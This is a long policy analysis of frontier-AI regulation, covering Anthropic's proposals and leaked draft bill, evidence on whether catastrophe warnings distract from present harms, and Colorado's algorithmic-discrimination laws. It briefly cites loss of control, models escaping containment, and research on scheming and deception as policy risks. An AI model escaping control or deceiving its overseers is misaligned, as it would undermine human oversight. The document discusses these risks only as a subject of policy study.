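When a company warns that its product might escape human control, it also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for slower development in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, boasting of a $30 trillion market and of beating OpenAI. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but asks why the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticises both President Trump's claim that no regulation is needed and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

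Some critics extend the charge to advocates. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worked to prevent AI catastrophe. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies.

In June 2026, Anthropic published a policy framework for compulsory independent testing, which would let the government block or delay dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only if their developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The framework listed four catastrophic risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development) but did not include discrimination among them.

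On 12 September Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to employees', that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but wanted to reassess parts of the plan. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent evaluators but said that a handful of entities must not control AI. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry accused American organisations of "fearmongering".

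In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation at the end of November: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. The speed limits would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The government could also block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

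David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that a big lab with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that many businesses now use small custom models. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $1 billion and 20% at one with $50 million.

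But Anthropic's June framework would exempt the smaller company unless it spent over $1 billion on research and development. Sacks's argument is therefore a good objection to rules that cover every developer, but it is weak against rules with thresholds like those. The exemption does have a drawback, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models, as VandeHei and Allen note, particularly those that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

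In September, Sacks suggested using product liability instead of an approval system to discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The threat of damages might well make companies more careful, but a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Liability would also have been of limited use to someone jailed based on a mistaken COMPAS score, who could not have proved the mistake.

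Better evidence of self-interest came from Anthropic's own draft of a federal law, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes several provisions that would have favoured developers:

- Outside evaluators could certify themselves, with no standards or licences.
- To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to the evaluators.
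- The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model unblocked.
- The law would override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Encode's Nathan Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thinks it would probably make frontier models harder to stop than they are under existing law. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

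Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a draft need not contain a company's ideal policy, but thinks Anthropic's willingness to offer these terms to Congress was a very bad sign. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and Anthropic said it would revise the bill. By November Amodei was again asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. This could be a sincere correction or a response to bad publicity.

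OpenAI's proposed framework has a similar weakness, since in both cases the company was much clearer about removing existing rules than about making new ones work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework covered preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors that the rest of it depends on.

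The industry's lobbying complicates the charge of capture. Many AI companies and investors have opposed frontier AI laws, and some have funded super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, to defeat candidates who support those laws. If warnings about catastrophe produced laws that helped big companies, those companies would have little reason to fight them. But a company could gain from the warnings while trying to avoid binding rules. The leaked draft fits this explanation better than it fits Sacks's, because its main benefit to Anthropic was weak enforcement, not a burden on smaller rivals.

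There is some evidence that Amodei means what he writes. Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, which is a real disadvantage in a race. He also admits that his strategy of setting a good example "works better if you are the leading company", and that being ahead accelerates the field. So on his own account, what is good for safety is often good for Anthropic's market position. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart, which is a reason to judge a bill by its text rather than by its sponsor's sincerity.

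The conflict of interest is also weaker evidence about advocates than about companies. On 4 September, eight days before Amodei's essay, a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website called for an independently verifiable agreement to pace development and stressed that the agreement would not replace government action. Encode publicly attacked Anthropic's draft even though both want federal action on catastrophic risk. Of the four objections, this one applies most clearly to frontier work itself, because the imagined organisation could be just as useful to a company that wanted weak rules no matter how many staff it kept working on courts. If the risk is real, though, the sensible response is to write stronger rules than the companies offer.

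### Who chose the new agenda?

People awaiting trial did not ask advocates to move on to frontier AI. Encode's staff, now mostly in Washington, work far from the county courts that use risk scores. A workshop report from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society calls community advocacy groups a "notable omission" from much work on AI safety. It suggests that these groups may have significant knowledge to offer but leaves open what their role should be. Someone who has been through a bail hearing may know, for example, that weekly meetings with a probation officer can cause someone to lose a job, which no audit of error rates would reveal.

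Revanur replies that volunteers could not speak for the public either. This only partly answers the objection, because defendants are a much smaller and more identifiable group than "the public". Encode could invite former defendants to speak for themselves, as it already does with bereaved mothers. Her reply explains why the staff do not claim to represent anyone, but not why courts are no longer on the agenda.

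A better defence of the shift is that defendants had not chosen the old agenda either, since sixteen teenagers chose it. Bail reformers took opposite sides on Proposition 25, and a person in jail who could not afford bail might well have wanted Encode to lose on the measure. Encode's student chapters probably had closer ties to local people when they worked on city surveillance, but students chose those campaigns too.

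The complaint is more serious when public officials narrow an agenda. Tech Policy Press reported that a draft of the European code of practice moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one. That left only weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation on the compulsory list. Legislators who had negotiated the EU's AI Act objected in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They called it "undemocratic" to use a code to reinterpret a law that elected legislators had agreed on.

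A private group may choose its own subject, so the same charge does not apply directly to Encode. But Encode also helps negotiate the text of California bills, which gives it more influence than an ordinary campaigner. The legislators who vote on those bills answer to defendants as much as to anyone else, but they learn about problems largely from the groups that come to them. Adding frontier AI to an organisation's work takes nothing away from defendants in this respect, but if the advocates who understand risk scores stop talking to legislators about courts, legislators may hear about the scores mainly from probation departments and vendors.

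## Does concern about catastrophe take attention from present harms?

Encode dropped algorithmic bias from its public programme after it took up frontier AI. The broader distraction claim, that such work takes attention or money from immediate harms, combines at least four claims, about the public, researchers, donors and lawmakers, and some could be true while others are false. The evidence so far counts against the claim that frontier AI work reduces public concern about immediate harms or the volume of research on them. Nobody seems to have collected the data needed to tell whether it diverts money from those harms or displaces them from lawmakers' agendas.

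In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes their editorial. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the harsher accusation that the public comes to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting a future apocalypse.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote such complaints as a formal argument:

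1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

They found little support for the first premise. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings about extinction. They also rejected the second premise, because attention to one risk of a technology can increase attention to its others. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in the answer. Even if they are right about both premises, the conclusion could still be true, because warnings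 about catastrophe might distract in some way that is not on the list, such as by drawing away donors or staff.

Swoboda and colleagues relied partly on a 2023 forum post for evidence that interest in present harms had not fallen. The post reported that searches for AI ethics had grown or held steady and that foundations were still funding work on it. This was a reasonable early check, but it came only months after extinction became a common subject in the news. Foundations often commit money years ahead, so a fall in funding might not have been visible yet. Later data are more useful if one knows what to look for.

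| Claim | What displacement would look like |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who read about extinction worry less about bias or job losses |
| Research | Ethics papers become rarer, or their authors move to safety |
| Money | Donors cut grants for work on discrimination to pay for frontier work |
| Lawmakers' agendas | Discrimination drops out of hearings, reports and bills as catastrophe enters them |

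### Public concern

The best test of the first claim is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which describes three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar across groups.

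Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For the "capability" question, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might combine two judgements, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

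The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. By convention, an adjusted p-value below 0.05 means that chance is an unlikely explanation, even after correcting for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
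| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. Six of the last seven changes are positive, though mostly too small to distinguish from zero. If reading about extinction had also distracted people from immediate harms, those seven changes should be negative. In June, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

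The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in June, when the estimate and its unadjusted p-value (0.45) imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as May's. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the June result cannot rule out an effect in Britain. The tasks also differed slightly, as May participants rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while June participants rated them all.

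A more important limit of the experiments is that people can rate every risk as serious. Someone who still rates bias 8 out of 10 might give her time or money to a campaign on extinction instead. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and offered people a petition in the earlier experiments, but their test of distraction uses only the ratings. Five headlines in one survey are also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful than the paper's title, concluding that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

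The experiments also could not show what happens when an editor picks one story over another, since the researchers chose what everyone read. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that American outlets' coverage of discrimination varied with their political leaning. Left-leaning outlets reported cases such as the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software matched her face to a carjacking suspect. In one category of risk, right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might cause mass harm or extinction. Some readers may therefore hear much more about one kind of danger, even if this would not make them care less about the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but leaves open how institutions use their funding,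 expertise and regulatory attention.

### Which messages move people to act?

A more recent survey did make people choose. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Respondents typically saw each message three or four times, alongside different alternatives. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

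Jobs ranked first among the message themes, followed by children. Existential risk had the lowest average score and ranked last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so some catastrophic risks seem easier to campaign on than extinction.

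This makes it less likely that talk of extinction is drawing public attention away from other AI harms, but the survey did not test that directly. Everyone saw messages on several themes, so it cannot show whether hearing about extinction lowered anyone's interest in the rest. The scores are also relative, so a theme can come last and still persuade many people. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilise the public to reduce AI risks, including extinction. Their finding that extinction is a poor slogan is somewhat more credible because it goes against the message people in their field have usually chosen.

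None of the six themes was racial bias or criminal justice. The closest was inequality, which also did badly overall, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to it more strongly than to any other theme. This evidence suggests that jobs and children's safety compete with biased bail scores for public concern more than extinction does. It also suggests why an organisation concerned with catastrophe might campaign on chatbots and children, as Encode does. Trippenbach and colleagues openly recommend this strategy because they expect public pressure over everyday harms to produce rules that also reduce the larger risks.

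### Research output

Researchers have limited time and conferences accept a limited number of papers, so if safety research were displacing ethics research, academic publishing is one place where it should be fairly easy to see.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They argue that AI safety has come to overshadow AI ethics and that it neglects harm to Black people. Silva did the work mainly on a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Oduro is at Data & Society.

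Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the papers from their titles and abstracts. A model first sorted every paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation of ordinary systems, or general machine learning. It labelled unclear cases as ethics or safety so that a second stage could remove mistakes. This left 5,202 possible ethics papers and 3,172 possible safety papers. In the second stage, a model used a longer prompt to classify the ethics or safety concern as a side note, an equal goal or the main goal of each paper. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where it was a side note, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

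To check the labels, they had a model from another company repeat the work on samples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 for the first decision to keep or drop a paper, but only 0.46 for whether ethics or safety was more than a side note. One of the researchers then reviewed the 131 disagreements and agreed with the original label in 96 of them, including 29 of the 34 about side notes. This is fairly reassuring about the trend, but the review relied on one person's judgement and would have missed papers that both models misread.

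| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38-fold |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8-fold |
| All other papers | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) | 2.7-fold |
| Total | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9-fold |

Between 2020 and 2025, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, growing faster than the conferences, and their share of accepted papers stayed between roughly 5% and 7%. Safety papers grew faster still and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Over the whole period, safety's share rose by 5.9 percentage points and ethics' share by 1.4, while the share of papers about neither subject fell by 7.3.

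Ethics research does not seem to have retreated from the large technical conferences into its own. The ethics conferences' share of all ethics papers fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025. In 2025 the seven technical conferences accepted more safety papers (1,255) than ethics papers (836), but ethics made up 4.2% of all their papers, apparently up from about 3% in 2020. The 2020 figure assumes that the same proportion of papers at the ethics conferences counted as ethics in 2020 as in 2025.

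Safety papers jumped from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. If they had displaced ethics papers, the ethics share would probably have fallen sharply at about that time, or individual researchers would have switched from publishing on fairness to publishing on alignment. The share did not fall sharply. Silva and Oduro did not follow the same authors from year to year, so they could not test whether researchers switched. Ethics might also have grown even faster without the boom in safety, but publication counts cannot show whether it would have. If its share had reached 8% in 2025, for example, there would have been about 1,600 ethics papers, 400 more than there were.

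*Studying People to Study AI* points out that a computational paper can cost less than a thousand dollars, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. When funders advertise grants for technical alignment, as OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute have done, researchers who study people may not apply at all. This would favour work on models over work on courts, even if nobody decided that courts matter less.

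### What counts as a safety paper

These results depend on a narrow definition of safety. Silva and Oduro counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because it resembles the one in most companies' safety frameworks. Roytburg and Miller's earlier study of co-authorship also included subjects such as robustness and uncertainty. Roytburg and Miller classified 1,882 of the papers that appear in both studies as safety, but Silva and Oduro's first stage classified only 27% of those the same way. The two studies agreed on 81% of ethics papers.

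A broader definition of safety would include robustness research, which was already under way in 2020. Safety would then start from a higher number, so its growth would probably look less dramatic, but ethics would still not appear to shrink. A narrow definition fits the distraction claim better because that claim is about catastrophe rather than robustness in general.

Even under this definition, few of the papers are directly about catastrophe. Interpretability, attacks on models to find their weaknesses, and alignment training account for 72% of the papers. Only 28 of the 2,182, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Many safety researchers may be motivated by concern about catastrophe without mentioning it in their abstracts, but the growth of the field is not a good measure of how much time they spend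 on extinction risk.

Silva and Oduro found that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Six of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset, and none mentions Black communities. The count depends partly on how they defined the classes, although they describe it as independent. They classify most research on social bias in language models as ethics, so a paper about racial bias is unlikely to be among the safety papers.

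Two other findings are harder to explain away. One category of safety research is defined to include tests for biased and unfair outputs, yet none of its 91 papers makes race a substantial topic. Silva and Oduro also found that only three of the 254 papers focused on race, across all classes, described racial harm in the language of safety. The others include research showing that filters for toxic language, a safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English.

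Safety researchers have built a large field that rarely deals with race. This is neglect, but it does not show that they drew attention away from the subject. Over the same period, the number of ethics papers focused on race grew from 17 to 69, and their share of ethics research stayed at 5–7%. It is reasonable to object that more of the new safety researchers could have studied race, but they might not have done so even if nobody had warned about catastrophe.

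The AI ethics literature can grow without adding much about criminal justice. Surveillance and policing was the main subject of only 27 of the 4,226 ethics papers, compared with 949 for privacy. The figure of 27 is too low for criminal justice as a whole, because some studies of bail scores are probably among the 883 papers on the fair allocation of opportunities and resources.

### Money

Spending on AI safety has grown fast. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

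Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, including Coefficient Giving. Its figures add up to nearly $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives to another, but these problems could hardly account for a threefold increase.

No comparable annual series exists for work on immediate harms. The largest commitment appears to come from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar. It announced $500 million over five years in October 2025, according to Klein (2026) in *MacArthur's $500M Humanity AI Bet*, a post on a grant-search company's blog. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has committed $73.5 million to 144 organisations under the heading "AI for humanity".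 The sums are smaller in Europe, where the European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. The 2026 total for AI safety is about ten times as large, even when the whole McGovern commitment is added to Humanity AI's annual average. The comparison is rough because it omits many civil-rights donors and Humanity AI also funds journalism and education. But an organisation choosing between the two subjects in 2026 would have reason to think far more new money was available for safety.

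That is a large imbalance, but it is not evidence that one side lost what the other gained. Two years of prominent warnings about extinction evidently did not stop ten foundations from announcing Humanity AI, a very large pledge to address other harms. Coefficient Giving also says it is significantly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare this year, so its extra money for AI safety does not seem to come from cuts to those causes.

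Higher pay elsewhere could draw specialists away from work on risk scores even if no foundation cut a civil-rights grant. Coefficient Giving encourages organisations it supports to spend more on salaries "to compete for top talent", and in September it said that staff time was the main limit on its own growth. Nobody appears to have counted how many specialists across the field have made such a move.

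Humanity AI's first grants also suggest that money for addressing present harms does not necessarily go to work on courts. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for AI Now, CDT and the Partnership on AI, all of which have worked on algorithmic discrimination. Data & Society received $3 million to lead a project bringing communities together in libraries to discuss AI. The announced purposes include labour, climate, education, journalism and civil rights in general, but none mentions courts, bail or policing. An advocate for defendants may have to compete for these grants with journalists and teachers as well as AI safety researchers.

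The 2023 forum post cited only a few individual grants as evidence, and the larger totals published since then do not track the same donors over time. Even a record of those donors' grants would omit the proposals they rejected.

### Lawmakers' agendas

Swoboda and colleagues thought politicians were still paying attention to immediate harms. They noted that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the frontier AI bill SB 1047. Later events weakened these examples. Newsom signed the bill's successor a year later, and the Trump administration dismantled Biden's policies. But the administration described those policies as barriers to innovation, which does not imply that it considered catastrophe more important than bias.

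*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from the states. It covers reports by all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Governors and legislatures set up these committees to study AI before making policy, so the reports show what worried officials, not only what became law. The paper matches every risk in the reports to a standard list drawn from 65 documents in the research literature. Thakur works at CDT, which campaigns against discrimination.

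| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 13% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals, in conflict with human ones | 0% | 48% |

These committees showed no sign that concern about catastrophe had pushed discrimination off the agenda. Discrimination appeared in most of their reports, and loss of control appeared in none.

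Most of the reports date from 2024 and early 2025, before states passed their main frontier AI laws, so they do not show what legislators discuss now. The count also gives a passing remark the same weight as a whole chapter. Without similar reports from before ChatGPT, nobody can say whether 61% was a rise or a fall.

The reports suggest that the hope of economic gain also competes for officials' attention. Eleven of the 18 committees wanted to use AI to help their state's economy, and across the sectors they discussed, their reports covered benefits in more depth than risks. Under public safety, they listed detecting criminal activity and tailoring rehabilitation among the benefits, and bias among the risks. A committee that sees software mainly as a way to improve policing might neglect biased scores without giving catastrophe any thought.

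Congress would be a better place to look for displacement, because its members heard a lot about both bias and catastrophe after ChatGPT's release. One Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses these hearings to trace the industry's influence rather than how the senators divided their time. Researchers could use the same transcripts to count the minutes spent on each subject and compare the totals with those from hearings on algorithms before 2022.

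## What has happened to state laws on discrimination and on frontier AI?

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination. Legislators repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect, and passed a weaker one. Meanwhile California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI. Most of the evidence is against the idea that one subject replaced the other, though the timing suggests it. Colorado did not pass a frontier law, and California and Illinois also have rules on automated decisions. Legislators made much the same concession on both subjects, giving up a duty to prevent harm but keeping duties to disclose information.

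### Colorado's first law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, covered AI systems that made a "consequential decision" or were a substantial factor in one. It listed decisions about education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A system's developer and its deployer (the business using it) had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. That term covered disparate impact as well as unlawful differences in treatment.

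The act also required a deployer to have a risk-management programme and an impact assessment, a written analysis of a system's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination. The deployer had to repeat the assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. A developer had to explain to deployers how it had tested for discrimination. If either learned that the system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. If the system contributed to a decision to turn someone down, that person could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with a human reviewing the appeal where technically feasible.

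A company that did all this was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments under certain conditions.

The impact assessments were the part of the act most like ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. But the attorney general could see them only on request, and the act exempted them from the state's open-records law, so no outsider could have found an error in one the way Barenstein found one in ProPublica's file.

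### How courts dropped out of the bill

Colorado's act would not have protected people awaiting trial, although an early version might have. As introduced, the bill listed "a criminal justice remedy" first among the decisions it covered. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) made this item more specific, naming assessments of criminal cases, analyses of sentences and plea agreements, and decisions on pardons, parole, probation or release. That wording would very probably have covered a bail tool.

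The Colorado General Assembly's *SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024) no longer includes the criminal-justice item in the list, and the final act did not restore it. The amendments give no reason. Concern about frontier AI is an unlikely explanation, because legislators also cut the original bill's duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting their design choices and training data. They made both cuts within a few weeks and may have wanted a narrower law that could pass.

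### Lawsuit and repeal

Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations, and businesses soon began to press for changes. In December 2024 BSA (2024), a software industry group, gave legislators a marked-up copy of the act that would have narrowed the definition of a consequential decision. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular session in 2025 or in a special session that August, when they postponed the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

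In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the act. According to EPIC, xAI argued that the act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The federal Department of Justice moved to join the lawsuit. The equal-protection claim may have targeted an exception in the act's definition of discrimination that let companies use AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity.

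A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI act on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). Legislators began deliberating on the replacement on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*.

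The lawsuit helps explain this speed but probably not the decision to weaken the act. Legislators had been trying to revise it since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), and a bipartisan committee had recommended the changes they adopted. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the first act, also sponsored its replacement. Polis had wanted less state regulation for some time and had publicly supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Weiser opposed.

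The federal campaign against Colorado's old law continued after its repeal. In July, a Trump administration proposal on state AI laws still singled out the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC thought the repeal might leave xAI with little to sue over. But Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law too, and the suit was still going on in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

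### What Colorado's new law requires

From 1 January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will require businesses to tell people when software materially influences a decision about their education, job, home, finances, insurance, health care or essential government services and benefits. A prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to describe it in plain language and explain what part the software played. The person can correct errors in their personal data, though not a score or a prediction, and can ask for a human to reconsider. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, must not default to the software's output, and must have the authority to change the decision, but the business has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

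The new act has no duty of care, risk-management programme, impact assessment or duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, so it no longer requires anyone to examine how a system treats whole groups. Suppose an employer's software rejects 60% of black applicants and 40% of equally qualified white applicants. A competent impact assessment under the 2024 act would have found the gap. Each rejected applicant will instead receive an explanation of one decision under the 2026 act, which cannot reveal the gap on its own.

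Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that the new act is "far from a deregulatory measure". In some ways it is broader than the old one. It removes exemptions for banks, narrows those for health-care organisations, and covers simple scoring software as well as AI. It applies when the software's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision, which is probably a lower threshold than before.

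Goodwin also expects companies to keep testing for bias voluntarily. When someone sues under existing discrimination laws, courts will divide the fault between the developer and the deployer, and neither can use a contract to pass its own share to the other. This gives a company that expects to be sued a real reason to test. But an applicant who cannot see how the software treated other people may never suspect discrimination, and a company that doubts anyone will sue may prefer not to have test results that a court could order it to produce.

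Enforcement will also be limited at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice and review requirements. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before going to court. Legislators set aside $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The remaining duties will depend partly on the attorney general's rules. Under a draft from October 2026, officials would presume that software had materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person affected, the decision-maker had reviewed that output, and the decision was consistent with it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter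 might reject an applicant for good independent reasons and happen to agree with the software.

That can happen, but the employer could use its own records to rebut the presumption. Without a presumption, an applicant or official would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking. Crenshaw's claim that the act itself requires only a trained human reviewer with the power to override a decision is weaker, because the act also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output.

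Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as "if-then" cut-offs. Depending on the wording, this could be a large exception. It could exempt an employer that scores job applicants by adding up points, as the Public Safety Assessment does for defendants, even if the results were unequal.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier law, SB 1047, also included a duty of care. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care, even before training began, to prevent a model from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. They would have needed a written safety plan, strong cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down completely, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

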